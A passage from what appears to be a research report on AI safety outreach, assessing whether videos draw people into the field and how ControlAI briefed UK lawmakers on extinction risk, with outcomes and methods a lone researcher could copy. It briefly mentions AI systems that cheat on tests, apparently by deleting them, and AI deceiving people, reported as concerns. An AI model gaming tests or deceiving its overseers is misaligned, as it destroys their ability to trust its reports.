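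His explanation is plausible and gives video makers something specific to try. But a legislator's office may spend just as little time on an email that takes 17 seconds to send. Trazzi himself warns that counting immediate actions could undervalue videos that start someone on a career change lasting years. He says he needed a podcast, the full text, two videos and a lot of editing before he properly understood the AI 2027 scenario, so it would be hard to credit any one of them.

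Evidence that videos bring people into the field is thin. Three people told Abramovitch that they owed their careers to Miles, and Trazzi has met "quite a few" people, some of them from MATS, who discovered AI safety through his podcast. Mox credits Miles with dozens of career changes but gives no source for the number. None of these reports shows what share of the field arrived through video, or how many of those people would have found it anyway.

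MATS could get the first of these numbers by asking applicants where they first heard of AI safety. With about 2,200 applicants, as in summer 2026, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. To find out whether a video causes people to join, 80,000 Hours could announce its next one to a random half of its newsletter subscribers and compare how many from each half apply for career advice. If 500 people applied from the half that didn't get the announcement, the test would usually detect an effect if about 590 applied from the half that did. But newsletter readers already know about the subject, so a video might affect newcomers differently.

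### How ControlAI got meetings with lawmakers

ControlAI, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, also approaches lawmakers directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, one of its policy advisors, Leticia García Martínez (2025), reports that she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings with staff only.

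She began by looking for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, which was slow. She then wrote to others who had shown no interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When they didn't answer, she kept sending polite follow-ups, because she reasoned that a busy office replies to whatever is at the top of the inbox when somebody has a free moment. She says nobody got angry and some people thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask who else might be interested, and if she couldn't reach that person, she asked for an introduction. She also got a few meetings by greeting people by name in the lobby.

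She doesn't report how many people she approached, so nobody can calculate her success rate. About a third agreed to meet her if she wrote to 200 people, but only one in 20 did if she wrote to 1,400. Someone with a full-time salary can keep going at the lower rate, but a researcher who does this on free afternoons might give up long before her first meeting.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to accept a 45-minute briefing, because it gave them information that nobody in their office had time to collect. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and many members of the Lords have none. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

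### What lawmakers asked

Lawmakers asked many basic questions and seemed glad to ask them in private. García Martínez expected them to ask how AI could cause extinction if she opened with that claim, and she felt she lacked the authority to make it herself. She therefore began with the 2023 extinction statement and showed the list of signatories. She could see lawmakers take the claim more seriously as they read the names.

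This seems to conflict with the message tests, in which appeals to experts and company heads did poorly. But her impression doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Lawmakers may also respond differently from the public, since they have to defend their positions to colleagues and journalists and can cite a list of Nobel laureates when they do.

Some suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She replied that scientists with no such interest had given the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to give up valuable shares to speak freely. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. She recommends answering such assumptions with a question, such as whether boards always prevent harm.

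Others doubted that AI was capable of much. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. She found concrete examples of worrying behaviour useful with these doubters, as Engagious did with the Hugging Face incident. People also assumed an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone, and she preferred to correct that before describing deception. The most discouraged lawmakers asked how governments could manage AI when they hadn't been able to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She answered that this failure was a reason to act before a technology spreads.

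She also learned to leave out arguments that lawmakers couldn't repeat, even persuasive ones, because a lawmaker who backs a campaign has to explain why in their own words. She favoured short lines such as "AI is grown, not built", and carried recent press articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep.

### What followed

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging the concern about extinction and calling for rules aimed at the most advanced systems. She treats this as her best evidence because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Signing publicly does carry some political risk. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably already more open to the message, so the one-in-three figure doesn't measure how often briefings change minds.

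The campaign then grew quickly. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), it had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, almost all of which ControlAI got by approaching strangers. Most of the paper's figures come from ControlAI, so they aren't an independent count.

These totals don't fit a steady rate of one in three. A third of the first 70 lawmakers is about 23, which leaves roughly 100 other supporters and only about 90 further meetings. Some lawmakers must have signed long after their briefing, signed without one, or attended a meeting with colleagues. Signing may also have become easier once dozens of others had signed. An early campaigner without a list of supporters is likely to get a lower rate than one calculated from the later totals.

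Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, provides some evidence that doesn't depend on ControlAI's own reports. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Hansard, 2026). He quoted the 2023 statement that García Martínez opened her briefings with, but he also quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, so something other than ControlAI may have first convinced him.

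Eleven MPs from three parties, including two of the campaign's supporters, then sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Such bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In July 2026, Kamal Ahmed reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the Lords, was leading a further push through the group.

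ControlAI has clearly helped get its subject discussed in Parliament, but whether it has changed policy is much less clear. When more than 100 parliamentarians had signed on to its campaign, Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that the government still considered existing rules sufficient. Judging the campaign's effect fairly would also require estimating how much lawmakers would have said about AI without it, since AI was constantly in the news at the time.

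### What one person could copy

An individual could copy most of García Martínez's methods for getting a meeting. Our researcher could read a lawmaker's past speeches in Hansard, write a short email, follow it up several times and ask for an introduction at the end of any meeting. Her own MP is a sensible place to start, since MPs' offices already spend much of their time on constituents. Staff are also worth meeting because García Martínez found that they ask more questions than lawmakers and are more open about what they don't understand, which can help her improve her explanation.

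A lone researcher couldn't easily copy the rest of ControlAI's approach. ControlAI paid for opinion polls, usually sent two people to a briefing, and had a campaign that lawmakers could join. She can still make a specific request, such as asking an MP to submit a written question about how the government checks AI systems that cheat on tests. Unlike most campaigners, she also has a result of her own that she can explain in detail.

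She may reach more people by helping an established channel than by starting one. AI in Context collects interesting papers, looks for stories that can illustrate a technical point, and asks outside experts to check its scripts. Each of its videos took about 450 hours of staff time. Offering the channel a clear account of the deleted tests would take an afternoon, so she would lose very little if it said no.

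She could also record every approach, reminder, reply and meeting, and what each lawmaker did in the following six months, since García Martínez's account leaves these out. If 10 of 100 lawmakers agreed to see her, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate would be about 5 to 18 per cent. Even with a range that wide, the next person without an organisation could estimate roughly how many emails to send before concluding that the approach had failed.
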